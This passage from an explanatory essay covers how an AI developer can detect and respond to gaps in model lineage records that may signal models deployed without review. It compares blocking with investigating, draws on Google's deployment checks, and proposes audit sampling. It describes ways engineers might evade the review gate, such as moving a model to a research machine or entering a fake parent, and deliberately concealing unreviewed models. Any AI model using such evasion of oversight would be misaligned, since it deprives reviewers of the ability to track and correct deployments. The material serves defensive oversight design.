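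*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection* argues that it is better to have analysts sort through more false alarms than to miss an attack. This is reasonable only if the analysts can keep up. Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that large organizations can see up to 232 security incidents a day, 51% of which are never resolved. A developer that chooses to investigate a lineage gap should therefore set a deadline for each case and stop the model if the case is still open by then.

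Blocking also encourages workarounds. Blijleven, Hoxha and Jaspers (2022), in *Workarounds in Electronic Health Record Systems*, note that staff devise them when a system's workflow doesn't fit how they prefer to work, and that they often reduce safety and efficiency. An engineer whose model is blocked might load it on a research machine instead, where reviewers can see neither the gap nor the model.

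A quicker workaround is to type a plausible parent into the blank field. If most people with unreviewed models did this, the developer's case would shift from the second row of the first table to the third, and the number of missed models would rise from 20 to 80. A gate that blocks blank fields can therefore remove the evidence that investigators rely on. Accepting "unknown" helps prevent this only if the engineer then gets a quick answer from a reviewer.

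Google has used both policies for ordinary software. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) reports that the company first ran its deployment checks in a mode that only reported problems, and its operations team ended up spending more time fixing problems than preventing them. New projects now usually start with blocking, after a short trial to check that the rules are correct, while existing projects still need some clean-up.

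Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes these checks in more detail for Borg, the system that runs the company's jobs. The rules are strictest for services with access to sensitive data. After a job starts, a separate process checks at least once a day that the job still meets the rules, and alerts its owners if it doesn't. In an emergency, an engineer can override the block by giving a reason, which the system logs and sends to the central security team. A similar log for models would be much better evidence than a lineage gap, because it would show reviewers exactly which models bypassed the gate.

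The same document says that iterative development of machine-learning code is poorly suited to human review before deployment, so Google uses other controls instead. An AI developer will probably need a similar exception for research runs.

The best policy depends on whether the model is already in use. The developer should block a model with an unexplained gap from new uses, because no one depends on it there yet and a delay would do little harm. If the model is already running, the developer should normally keep it running while investigating. A 3% chance of a missed review rarely justifies shutting down a service, but a 52% chance might if the model can access the company's source code. In that case, the developer could first cut off that access and leave the rest of the service running.

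### Forgotten or hidden

Most people who leave gaps are probably not hiding anything. Ramsauer and colleagues asked 18 Linux developers about changes that seemed to have skipped the public list. All 14 who replied confirmed that they had never posted the changes there. Maintainers typically said they had forgotten. One had skipped the list 40 times in seven months and was surprised that the number was so high. Some parts of the kernel controlled by a single company appeared to use internal review instead, so outsiders may not have been able to see that those changes were reviewed.

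Someone who wants to hide an unreviewed model has good reason to avoid leaving a gap in its lineage. If only 20% of deliberately hidden models had gaps, compared with 25% of ordinary ones, the ratio in Bayes' rule would be 0.8, and finding a gap would make concealment slightly less likely. Gaps are therefore more useful for detecting forgetfulness than deliberate concealment.

Other signs better distinguish forgotten entries from deliberate gaps. Forgotten entries tend to have a shared cause, such as a conversion tool that never records its source or a team that has just changed its software. A gap is more suspicious if the log is missing for only one job, or if somebody edits the parent field after a reviewer asks about it. Even a deliberate gap can have an innocent explanation. Welch and colleagues found signs that some crews had switched off their vessels' tracking to avoid pirates or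 hide good fishing grounds from competitors. An AI team might similarly keep a sensitive project out of the shared registry to prevent leaks, and have it reviewed elsewhere.

The reviewer should save a copy of the relevant logs and then ask the model's owner what happened. Copying the logs first takes little effort and protects them if the owner has something to hide. The company should also make it easy for engineers to admit they forgot to fill in a field. If they expect punishment for leaving it blank, they will learn to enter something whether or not it is true.

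Random checks of complete records can find unreviewed models that a search for gaps misses. In the version of the example with good records and many false entries, 377 of the 400 models in use would have no gap, and 80 of those would be unreviewed. An auditor who picked ten of the 377 at random and compared each record with the job's log and the reviewers' own files would have about a 91% chance of finding at least one unreviewed model.
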